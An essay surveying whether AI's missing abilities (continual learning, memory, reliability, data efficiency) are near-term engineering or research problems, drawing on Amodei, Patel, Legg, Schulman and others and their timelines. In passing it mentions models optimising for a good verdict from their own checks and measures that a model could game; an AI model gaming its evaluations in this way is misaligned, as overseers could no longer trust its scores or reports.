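# Are AI's remaining gaps, such as continual learning and reliability, near-term engineering problems?

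## The four missing abilities and why they bear on timelines

Large language models are programs that produce text, code and other output by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a sequence. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to them and increasingly run them as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to pursue a goal over many steps. These systems match or beat experts on many written tests, but they still lack four abilities that an ordinary employee has. They do not keep learning from their work, they have no lasting memory of their own, they fail in ways that are hard to foresee, and they need far more data than a person to learn a skill.

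How soon these gaps close matters for judging when, or whether, current methods will lead to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts about what still kept AI systems from automating most mental work. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* lists eight limitations, including reliability and "learning on the job".

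### From training to use

Language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small computing units. Numbers called weights determine how strongly each unit affects the next, and they store what the model learns in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, describes how developers set these weights.

During pretraining, the developer feeds the network text split into word pieces called tokens and has it guess each next token. After the guesses, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the right tokens more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming, because these help it guess. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

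The model then goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Sometimes the score reflects which of two answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, for instance by running the code the model wrote.

Once the developer releases the model, its weights usually stay fixed, or "frozen". Every user gets the same weights, and using the model does not change them. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news outlet Transformer, points out that even praising an answer leaves them unchanged. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which proposes giving agents a store of skills outside the weights, says developers freeze the weights because constant updating is costly and complex. A model that adjusted itself to every user would also be easy to corrupt,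 and training on new material can damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers do update their models, by training them further on fresh data or releasing a successor, but they do it in batches and when they choose.

Beyond its weights, a released model can use only what fits in its context window, the text it can process at one time. This includes the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the model's own earlier output. By early 2026 several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens, and two million is roughly 25 novels. A model can learn a new task from a few examples or a correction within the window, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI first demonstrated it in 2020 with GPT-3.

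When the session ends, the window empties, and the next session starts from the same weights. Some products still seem to remember their users because the software around the model saves notes in a separate database and pastes them back into the window when they look relevant. Transformer compares this external memory to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

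### Learning on the job, memory, reliability and data

Continual learning means making lasting improvements from experience while in use, without losing earlier skills. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes its absence from a user's perspective. Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help produce the show. The models did a passable job but never improved, while the show's human editors kept noticing small things and became very good. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and having the next one play from notes on what went wrong, a method by which nobody would learn the instrument, however good the notes became.

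Without continual learning, agents have to solve the same problems repeatedly. *Learning on the Job* (2026), by The Memory Company, describes an agent that works out a difficult request today and "starts from zero when it recurs tomorrow". The firm's solution is to store lessons from each episode as written rules, without changing the model's weights. Success rates rose in its tests as the rules accumulated, though the firm has an interest in that result. The definition of continual learning leaves open where the improvement is stored, and much of the later argument is about whether written notes can hold enough of it.

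Long-term memory is the narrower ability to retain what happened and recall it later. Patel sometimes writes essays with a model, paragraph by paragraph. The model's early suggestions are bad and Patel rewrites them. After a few paragraphs the suggestions become good, but the model loses what it learned about Patel's style when the session ends. Summaries help only partly. Patel reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo a hard-won improvement after the session was summarized, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

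Some writers treat memory and continual learning as one ability, as *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) does when it discusses a scoring scheme that compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but zero on "long-term memory storage", the only ability on which both it and GPT-4 scored zero. The two are still worth distinguishing because continual learning also includes learning skills. A note can record that a client dislikes fast cuts, but it is much less clear that anyone could write down a video editor's sense of when to cut.

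The human brain uses different systems to store new events and to build general knowledge. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores events quickly and keeps them fairly separate, so a single event can be remembered without disturbing older memories. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes slowly and builds up general knowledge over many experiences. A language model has rough counterparts to both, since its context window takes in new material immediately and its weights hold general skill. But it lacks a lasting version of the fast store and a regular way to move material from there into the weights.

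Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds at tasks it can do. A customer-service agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan" has the skill but isn't reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it still works when the wording or surroundings change slightly, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm it does when it fails.

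Their measure for repeated runs can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. If an agent succeeds on a task in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the task scores $(2p-1)^2$, and the agent's consistency is the mean score over all tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time overall. One always solves the same half of the tasks and never the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other has an even chance on every task, so its consistency is 0. An employer could give the first agent the tasks it can do and keep the others for people, but someone would have to check all of the second agent's work.

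Long tasks make this worse because small errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, makes independent errors and never fixes them will complete a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so this calculation overstates the problem, but it shows how much a small error rate can reduce success on long tasks.

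Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. The usual comparison is with a child learning to talk. According to *Baby Scale* (2026), children receive 10 million to 100 million words in early development, while modern language models are often trained on 1 trillion to 10 trillion. That is ten thousand to a million times as many. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) finds that children learn more from each additional stretch of language than from the one before, whereas language models show no such acceleration, even when trained on speech addressed to children.

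The raw ratio is an imperfect comparison because a child also learns from seeing, touching and getting answers, which a word count leaves out. A model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages from its trillions of words, as well as the vocabulary of a three-year-old. The figures describe learning in the weights. Inside the context window, a model may need only a handful of examples, but it loses what it learned when the session ends.

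A system can have one of the four abilities without the others. A company could make a model learn continually by retraining it every night on the day's work. But if the model needed ten thousand instances of a mistake before it stopped making it, this would be little use to a firm where the mistake happens twice a year. Another system might keep a perfect, searchable record of every conversation and still misread one invoice in fifty, at random. The software that flies an aircraft learns nothing, but it responds the same way every time, as certification requires.

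The four abilities also depend on one another. Experience on the job is scarce, so a system that needs many examples to learn cannot learn much from it. An agent that keeps a good record of its past errors may stop repeating them, which helps with systematic errors but does little for random ones.

### Why forecasts depend on the gaps

If the gaps close soon, little may stand between present systems and transformative AI. On this reasoning, Khoja and Hiscott go through the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points, estimate how hard each would be to supply, and derive a date from those estimates. Nearly all the uncertainty in their estimate comes from continual learning. Patel thinks progress could jump once a model can learn on the job, because copies working in a million offices could combine what they learn, while a human accountant's experience stays largely with that accountant.

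If the gaps are fundamental, rising test scores make such a system look closer than it is. A typical test provides everything the model needs, starts with an empty context window and ends within one session, so an inability to learn over six months doesn't lower the score. Most tests also report average success from a single run. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released over about two years, through repeated trials on two sets of agent tasks. Accuracy rose quickly over that period, but reliability improved only a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a broader "evaluation gap", in which systems do well in tests but worse in real use.

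Forecasts that extend a trend line have the same problem. A common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. In 2025 AISI cited measurements by the research group METR showing that the horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months, and noted that the trend would reach month-long tasks by 2030 if it continued. That projection uses a 50% success rate. An employee who completed only half of their month-long assignments would not keep the job, and a person who has spent a month on a project has usually learned a great deal about it.

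The essay *Continual Learning* takes the doubt further, arguing that forecasters can extrapolate from past progress in mathematics or coding, but nobody can say when an ability that scores zero will arrive, because there is no trend to extrapolate. This was a fair objection to the scoring scheme that Khoja and Hiscott used. It is weaker now that researchers measure how much agents improve with experience, though these tests are too new to provide a long record.

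All of this assumes that the gaps matter for AI's impact, which not everyone accepts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, expects language models to be transformational even if they never learn continually.

### Three kinds of problem

An engineering problem here means one that known methods will solve given enough money, data, computing power and careful work. Progress tends to show up as scores that improve from one model to the next. A research problem is one that no known method solves well enough, so somebody has to find a new one. The new method may well fit onto existing models, but nobody can schedule its discovery. A limit in principle is a gap that no amount of effort will close while the design stays the same, so any claim of such a limit has to name the design. Here the design is a language model with frozen weights, and the claim doesn't cover other designs, including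 a language model whose weights keep changing.

Khoja and Hiscott use a similar scale, from "business-as-usual" engineering through "standard breakthroughs", such as the first reasoning models in 2024, to "paradigm shifts" on the order of the pretrained transformer. They class false statements as an engineering problem, partly because some companies' models already made far fewer than others did. They class continual learning as needing a standard breakthrough. The paradigm-shift class describes the size of an advance, not a limit in principle, but such a limit would make a paradigm shift necessary.

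Whether a problem needs engineering or research is easier to judge after it has been solved. Patel observes that the training recipe behind reasoning models looks simple on paper, since it has the model solve mathematics and coding problems that a computer can check. Yet it took about two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues at AISI attribute much of the progress up to September 2025 to greater computing power, and say it is uncertain how much of the remaining progress will need fundamental research. They drew mostly on experts who expect larger language models to be enough, so the question was unsettled even within that group.

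Nor do the four gaps have to fall into the same class. Someone might reasonably regard reliability as engineering and continual learning as research. Still, most of the debate sorts itself into three positions:

- The gaps are an engineering problem, and longer context windows, better notes and more training will close them, or make them unimportant, within a few years. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei is a prominent advocate, and a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast gave a whole segment to the question "Is continual learning necessary?"
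- The gaps are a research problem, and will yield only to a few ideas that nobody has yet made work. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the problems "tractable" but "still difficult" on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025.
- The gaps are a limit in principle for language models with frozen weights, because understanding something really new requires a change in the weights, and no quantity of text in the window can stand in for it.

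## The case that engineering will close the gaps within a few years

Dario Amodei gave the fullest public version of this view in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. His target is a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a large number of AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He argues that such systems may not need continual learning at all, because broad training and a long context window can do the same job. He also argues that continual learning will probably arrive soon anyway.

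### From broad training to a long window

The first argument goes back to "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document Amodei wrote in 2017. He argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, chiefly computing power, plenty of varied data, long training, and a training goal that keeps rewarding improvement however far training goes. If he is right, a missing ability usually means that training has been too short or too narrow.

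Amodei's evidence comes from the early GPT models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 mostly on fiction, and it generalised poorly to other kinds of text. The company then trained GPT-2 on a wide sample of web pages, and the model began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression that nobody had taught it. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is now going through the same change. Developers began with mathematics contests, moved on to programming and are now adding many other tasks. Scores rise by about the same amount with each doubling of training time.

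Patel objected that whole companies now build practice environments to teach models to use Slack or a web browser, which seems strange if models can learn on the fly. Amodei replied that developers want variety and aren't trying to cover every skill, just as they never tried to show a model every possible sentence in pretraining.

Amodei describes in-context learning as like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term", and says a million tokens in the context window "can be days of human learning". That is about right if learning means reading, since a million words take 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute, or about eight working days. But six months in a job is about fifteen times as long, and an employee spends most of it watching, trying things and getting corrected, which a word count doesn't capture.

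Amodei says these two things "may just be enough" to produce the country of geniuses, but adds "I don't know for sure". He is more confident that they will go a large part of the way and earn AI companies trillions of dollars. He points out that coding agents already do well without learning on the job, and that earlier supposed barriers, such as the claim that models could handle grammar but not meaning, disappeared as training grew. He calls the enormous amount of data that models need "a genuine puzzle", but thinks it probably doesn't matter, since pretraining does some of the work that evolution did for people.

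Reliability comes up mainly in discussions of computer use, where a model operates ordinary software through the screen. Amodei recalls that scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, rose from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months. Amodei also says computer use still has to "pass a point of reliability" and counts this among the things holding back deployment.

The second argument is that continual learning will arrive anyway. Amodei said that Anthropic is working on it and that there are "a bunch of ideas", one of which is simply a longer context window. Patel pointed out that people report worse results as the window fills, and asked what would make 10 million or 100 million tokens work. "This isn't a research problem," Amodei answered. "This is an engineering and inference problem." (Inference means running the finished model, which needs a great deal of chip memory when the window is long.)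 He said quality drops when a company trains a model on short texts and then sells it with a long window, so the fix is to train on long texts. Patel wondered whether longer texts would leave fewer training examples for the same computing power, but moved on before Amodei could reply.

### What odds Amodei gives

Patel asked when an AI that had worked with him for six months would be as good as a human video editor who had done the same. Amodei answered that the AI would study Patel's earlier interviews, the history of edits and the audience's reactions online, ask the staff questions, and do the job from that. On this account, the AI could look up most of what the human editor learns over months.

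The interview contains several forecasts, and they differ in strength:

- For the country of geniuses within ten years, Amodei gives 90%. About half of the remaining doubt covers shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories. The other half covers tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel.
- For software engineering from start to finish, Amodei expects one or two years, barring shocks of that kind.
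- For continual learning, Amodei sees "a good chance" within a year or two, but attaches no percentage to it.
- For the video editor, Amodei has a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", of one to two or perhaps one to three years. The confidence that it will happen within ten years is "99%, 95%".

The ten-year figures are slightly inconsistent, which is a reason to treat them as spoken estimates rather than the output of a model. The date of the editor forecast also depends on the general one. Amodei expects AI to edit videos once the country of geniuses exists, so the even odds are not a separate judgement about how soon anyone will solve on-the-job learning. His one long-run doubt is about work that is hard to check, which seems to include editing, since the quality of a cut is largely a matter of taste.

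Counting from February 2026, the year or two for continual learning runs out in February 2028 and the three years for the editor in February 2029, so neither forecast has failed yet. Anthropic's official forecast comes due sooner. In a March 2025 submission to the White House science office, the company said it expected powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027". Redwood Research quotes the submission in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and is sceptical of that date. In the February interview, Amodei still had a hunch of 2026 or 2027, but said it could be off by a year or two.

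### What the companies have said

In the summer of 2025, Amodei described continual learning as "not as difficult as it seems" and mentioned "some evidence". Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, another prominent Anthropic researcher, went further and predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, though what counts as "satisfying" is debatable. That year is nearly over, and Patel (2026), who had pressed the companies hardest on this point, still wrote on 24 November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at work because of it.

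Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, makes a more cautious version of this case. In Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, he says current systems are "not very good at continual learning" but sees no "fundamental blockers" and expects the gaps to close "over a number of years". He suggests that a system could first store new information in a searchable episodic memory and later train it into the underlying model. He adds that this needs "algorithmic and architectural changes" as well as more data, which puts this part of the forecast closer to research than to engineering.

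Shane Legg's dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) are still early. The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* that he gives even odds of a system by 2028 that can do the mental tasks people typically can. He expects full AGI, which would cover everything human minds can do, three to six years after that. Since Legg counts learning a new job among the tasks minimal AGI must do, his 2028 forecast in effect covers continual learning too.

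According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had built a "research intern", which works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's public goal is to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Someone who runs a research project for months has to learn from failed experiments, so meeting that goal would require some way to close the learning gap. This could be good notes and a long context window, or a new way of updating the weights.

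Outside the large companies, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects more scaling to produce something indistinguishable from the human ability to learn continually. Lambert, quoted in Transformer, calls continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle so attractive to researchers that it distracts them.

Another argument, that AI will do the research needed to close the gaps, became prominent during 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, describes a future in which Claude could be "continuously improved by Claude itself", but says "We are not there yet". ABC News reported that by September Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development under human supervision. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its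 systems twice as fast as in the year before.

This argument has persuaded Patel, at least on dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that superintelligence seemed the better part of a decade away earlier in the year, and now expects it by 2030. This does not mean Patel accepts Amodei's first line of argument. In August, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel still held that AIs which only pass written notes from session to session cannot do whole jobs as well as people. Someone can think that the gaps need real research and still expect them to close within a few years, if machines can do the research quickly. The distinction between the engineering view and the research view is therefore less useful for predicting dates than it was in 2025.

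Forecasters disagree widely about how quickly this could happen. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Daniel Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AIs more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

### Why the gaps may close gradually

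Several people on both sides of the argument think continual learning will improve gradually rather than be solved all at once. In late 2025, Patel compared it with in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 but did not solve. Context windows then grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 128,000 in GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, and later to a million or more. Each increase was useful, and there is still room to improve. Patel expected the first products sold as continual learning to be partial in the same way.

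Three researchers expressed a similar view in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a September conversation with Beren Millidge, Charlie O'Neill and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. *我們距離RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese summary by 张, reports that all three expect the time between model updates to shrink from about three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, at which point continual learning would really be solved. O'Neill's example of how far this has gone is Cursor, which tests its programming model Composer every five hours, releases the new version if it scores better on an internal test, and otherwise discards it.

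If progress does come this way, companies can earn money from a method before it is perfect. A model that remembers a client's preferences for a month is worth paying for even if it forgets them after that. Amodei expects AI research itself to follow the same pattern, in "soft, smooth exponentials". In February he estimated that coding models were speeding up the work by 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

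But gradual progress is better evidence that continual learning will be useful soon than that it will be solved soon. Patel, using the same comparison, thought in late 2025 that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Faster updates also solve only part of the problem, because updating a model every hour for all its users doesn't by itself teach it what one employer likes. O'Neill warned that repeated small updates for a single company eventually cause catastrophic forgetting.

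Safety testing could also slow things down. In the keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), Stephanie Chan suggests that continual learning agents may soon be widely used, but points out that many current methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a fixed model. A company that tests a model in March would have to check whether the results still hold in April, after a month of learning.

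### The missing details

The weakest step in Amodei's case is going from "a bunch of ideas" to "a good chance" within two years. He says, "I won't go into all of them in detail," and describes only one, a longer context window. That is understandable for a company with competitors, but it leaves outsiders with little to assess. Google has disclosed more, publishing designs in which part of the network keeps changing during use. Transformer reports that Ali Behrouz, the lead author of one of these papers, doubted that its design would be enough.

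The choice of example also weakens the argument's structure, because Amodei's two routes overlap. A long context window is half of the first route and the only named part of the second. If there are skills that a model can't acquire by reading, however much it reads, both routes run into trouble. They are independent only if the ideas that Amodei did not describe include a good way to change the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research has brought such methods closer than people commonly assume.

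Amodei also acknowledges that he is some distance from the technical work. He says the memory problems in serving long contexts now involve a level of detail "I'm no longer able to follow", and that running a company of 2,500 people makes it hard to have concrete research insight. His confidence presumably draws on what Anthropic's researchers tell him and on the company's internal results. Those may be very good evidence, but nobody outside the company can check them.

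The companies that forecast success also sell the product, and a customer or investor who expects AI workers to learn on the job by 2028 has more reason to commit now. Anthropic's *Announcements* page gives 10 November 2026 as the start of the roadshow for its stock market listing. This financial interest doesn't make the forecasts false, but a forecast from inside a company should count for less than a published method or a test that others can repeat.

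Past forecasts help somewhat in deciding how much less. Patel credits Amodei with correctly predicting in 2023 that within three years, an hour's conversation with an AI would be hard to tell from one with a well-educated person. But Patel had assumed that such a system would automate much of white-collar work, and it did not. In October 2023, Legg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he saw "relatively clear paths forward" on memory and learning and no big blockers. More than two years later, he still listed continual learning among the things AI systems do badly, and he again saw no fundamental blockers.

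## The case that a few research breakthroughs are still needed

Dwarkesh Patel takes a middle position between Amodei's confidence and the claim that language models can never learn as people do. In two essays in 2025, he argued that learning on the job is a research problem. He still holds that view, though he has since changed his predicted dates.

### Feedback that does not accumulate

In the June essay, Patel (2025) argues that employees are valuable less for their raw intelligence than for how they improve over time by learning the context, examining their own failures and picking up small efficiencies. He uses the saxophone comparison to argue that written instructions can't replace this kind of learning.

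Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, told Patel that even if AI progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them with today's models within five years. Patel thinks less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. In his view, the models could do many of the subtasks passably, but a firm could not use them as employees because they would never learn how that firm works.

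An obvious remedy is to give each user's model its own reinforcement learning. Patel replies that the show's editors became good without anyone building a practice environment for each part of their work. A smarter model might turn an employer's vague remark into exercises and train on them. Patel can imagine this, but he thinks it sounds very hard and doubts that it would work across many kinds of task.

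Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, answered that people may learn on the job much as reinforcement learning works, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. On Greenblatt's account, models do this worse because they are poor at judging their own work, especially once they start optimising for a good verdict, and because they learn too little from each example. Both gaps are differences of degree and are shrinking. Greenblatt also suspected that simple fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) with a little reinforcement learning would handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy feature.

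If Greenblatt is right, the missing learner is a better version of something that already exists, which brings the middle view closer to the engineering view. Improving current methods won't produce that learner if Patel is right. Greenblatt's median date for dramatic change was also about 2032, though, so the two hardly disagreed about when it would happen, only about how.

### What the spending on training suggests

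AI companies pay other firms to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, which would make this spending a waste, or human-level AI is not close, since people don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use.

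Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes, compares the practice to building the expert systems of earlier decades, when developers had to program in specialists' knowledge rule by rule. Now specialists write out examples of their reasoning, and developers train models to imitate those examples. Millidge sees the need for so much of this work as a sign that the models "still lack the critical core of learning".

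Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said this was a textbook problem that a model could easily be trained to solve. Patel agrees but thinks this answer misses the difficulty. Each lab prepares its slides differently, and every job involves many small judgements like this one, which change from day to day. Building a training pipeline for each one would cost more than it saved.

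Patel makes a similar point about robots. A person can learn to operate existing robot hardware by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware is already good enough for useful work. Robots can't learn from so little practice, so developers have to compensate by collecting data in a thousand different homes.

One reply is that training a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for using browsers and terminals, but not for skills specific to one company.

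The spending is weaker evidence than Patel's dilemma suggests. A company that expected continual learning in three years would still want a product to sell in the meantime, and would buy practice environments to get one. So the purchases show that developers don't expect a human-like learner within the next product cycle or two, but they are weak evidence of what developers expect by 2029. The macrophage example is the stronger part of the argument because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

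### How Patel's dates moved

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. Patel also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. Patel saw no obvious way to fit such learning into current models, but noted that seven years is a long time in this field, since GPT-1 had appeared only seven years earlier.

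Patel also expected the chance of a breakthrough to fall after 2030. Developers had been increasing the computing power used for training more than fourfold each year, and they will run short of chips, electricity and money if they keep that up. Progress will then have to come mostly from better algorithms.

One *AI 2027* author, who helped write that scenario of rapid AI progress, commented that their views were closer than they seemed. The author gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, expecting automated programmers to speed up research enough to bring ideas otherwise due in 2032 years earlier. The first version would be crude, with developers adding a training run on new workplace data every week and later every day.

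In December Patel rejected this reasoning, calling it "super implausible" that an automated researcher would solve a problem that had defeated people for most of a century "while not having the basic learning capabilities that children have". Patel predicted that by 2030 AI would have made large progress on continual learning and be earning hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, but that much knowledge work would still not be automated and some other ability would still be missing.

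Patel's views then shifted during 2026. A June essay, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next paradigm*, discussed the possibility that six months of work might fit into a context window, which would remove the need to put the lessons into the weights. By November Patel had accepted much of the argument that had seemed so implausible a year earlier. Patel now forecasts superintelligence by 2030, on the assumption that AIs will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and thinks it could come as early as 2027.

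Two things changed Patel's mind. One was that Anthropic's pace of development had doubled. METR measured this on well-defined tasks during three months inside the company and attributed it mostly to Anthropic's own use of AI. The other was that AI systems had gone from failing at school competitions to solving famous open problems in mathematics in about two years. They did it with great persistence and skill at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and Patel thinks AI research rewards the same qualities. Sholto Douglas has argued to Patel that someone could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years earlier, because other researchers had already identified attention, its main component, as useful.

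The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel answers that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies care far more about what works than about new theory. Cindy Wu objected that before a measure can be improved, somebody has to define it in a way that a model can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel replied by suggesting several measures. One of them, how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, bears directly on the learning gap. A research agent could work on improving that speed for months without anyone's taste or judgement. But a system that learns new games quickly might not also learn a biologist's slides.

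Patel has changed the estimate of how quickly machines will do the missing research, but has almost the same opinion of the models themselves. In late November, Patel said that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor".

### What insiders think remains

Other researchers differ on how much is left to discover. The most optimistic answer is the title of Sequoia Capital's interview with Bob McGrew, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. By contrast, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sees 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that has now given way to another age of research. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at the engineering side of AI development within a few years but does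 not think this will change what kind of thing they are. The blogger Scott Alexander describes Yann LeCun's view in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*.

| Speaker and employer | Date | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI | 2025 | The breakthroughs needed for AGI already exist | Sequoia Capital |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly OpenAI | October 2025 | AGI "is still a decade away" | Dwarkesh Podcast |
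| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | Another age of research begins in 2026 | *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* |
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta | Described in May 2026 | The first AGI may use deep learning but will not be a language model | Astral Codex Ten |
| John Schulman, Thinking Machines | September 2026 | AI beats top experts at all computer-based work in 3 to 4 years | 张 |
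| Beren Millidge, Zyphra | September 2026 | The same in about 5 years, later in neglected fields | 张 |
| Charlie O'Neill, Baseten | September 2026 | The same in 5 to 10 years | 张 |
| Nathan Lambert, Allen Institute for AI | October 2026 | Faster engineering will not make models "dramatically different in nature" | Lambert |

These people are talking about different things. McGrew, who ran research at OpenAI, meant basic ideas, and thought the newest one, reasoning, still had a large "overhang" of unused improvements. Sutskever means a property that models lack, and said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". LeCun objects to the type of model. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Lambert expects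 scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning, but doesn't expect general superintelligence to follow from it.

Whether an advance is called a breakthrough or engineering can depend on who describes it. Khoja and Hiscott count the first reasoning models as a breakthrough, but the engineers who built them might well remember two years of debugging. Two people could therefore expect the same work to take the same time and still disagree about whether AGI needs another breakthrough or only engineering.

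A broader group of researchers was more doubtful than most of the people in the table. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents, mostly academics, thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question does not distinguish between respondents who expect one modest addition and those who would start from scratch, and the answers predate the advances of 2026.

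### The September 2026 discussion

Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill gave their reasons in more detail when Patel asked them what the most likely technical explanation would be if superintelligence had still not transformed the world by 2036, assuming no war or ban had intervened.

Millidge suggested that AI might become extremely good at everything people put into a test or a training environment, yet fail to carry that skill over to real work. For that to happen, continual learning would also have to prove extremely hard. Millidge thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already improves models on tasks outside their training.

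Schulman described a cycle that might go on for longer than people expect, in which a new model amazes everyone and then starts to feel dumb after a month of use. Each release catches up with people in some areas, but the weakest remaining ones, such as judgement or checking its own work, still limit how useful it is overall, so a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make its user a hundred times more productive.

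Moore's law describes steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but engineers sustained that growth through a series of separate inventions. According to the transcript in 张, O'Neill sees language models the same way. When returns from pretraining diminished, researchers added reinforcement learning, and progress continued. If the next step needs another invention of this kind, O'Neill is not sure that models trained by the current recipe could find it, however many copies run at once. That would depend on how much the best possible learner differs from a transformer with reinforcement learning, which nobody knows.

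Schulman recalled a case where researchers had overestimated what was missing. Training models to predict the next word worked, even though some people at OpenAI in its early days felt it could not lead to intelligence. They thought they needed a better training goal, because the important parts of a text contribute so little to the prediction score that noise would drown them out.

The three also forecast when an AI would be able to work remotely on complex projects for a month and cooperate with colleagues. O'Neill said about a year if the software has good programming interfaces, and two if the AI has to click through a browser. Millidge said three years, because real jobs contain so many odd small tasks. Schulman expected a usable version in about a year that would be better at some things than others. Schulman and Millidge expected a tenfold rise in AI researchers' productivity in two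 years, and O'Neill expected it in five to ten.

O'Neill expects AI to be able to do a remote worker's job in a year or two, but thinks superhuman experts are perhaps a decade off. O'Neill thinks AI can't surpass experts everywhere until someone fixes its weaknesses in continual learning and in combining very long stretches of context, because too many of the world's tasks depend on them. A one-month project apparently doesn't require those fixes. So even a researcher who takes these weaknesses seriously can expect AI to do a good deal of office work before anyone fixes them.

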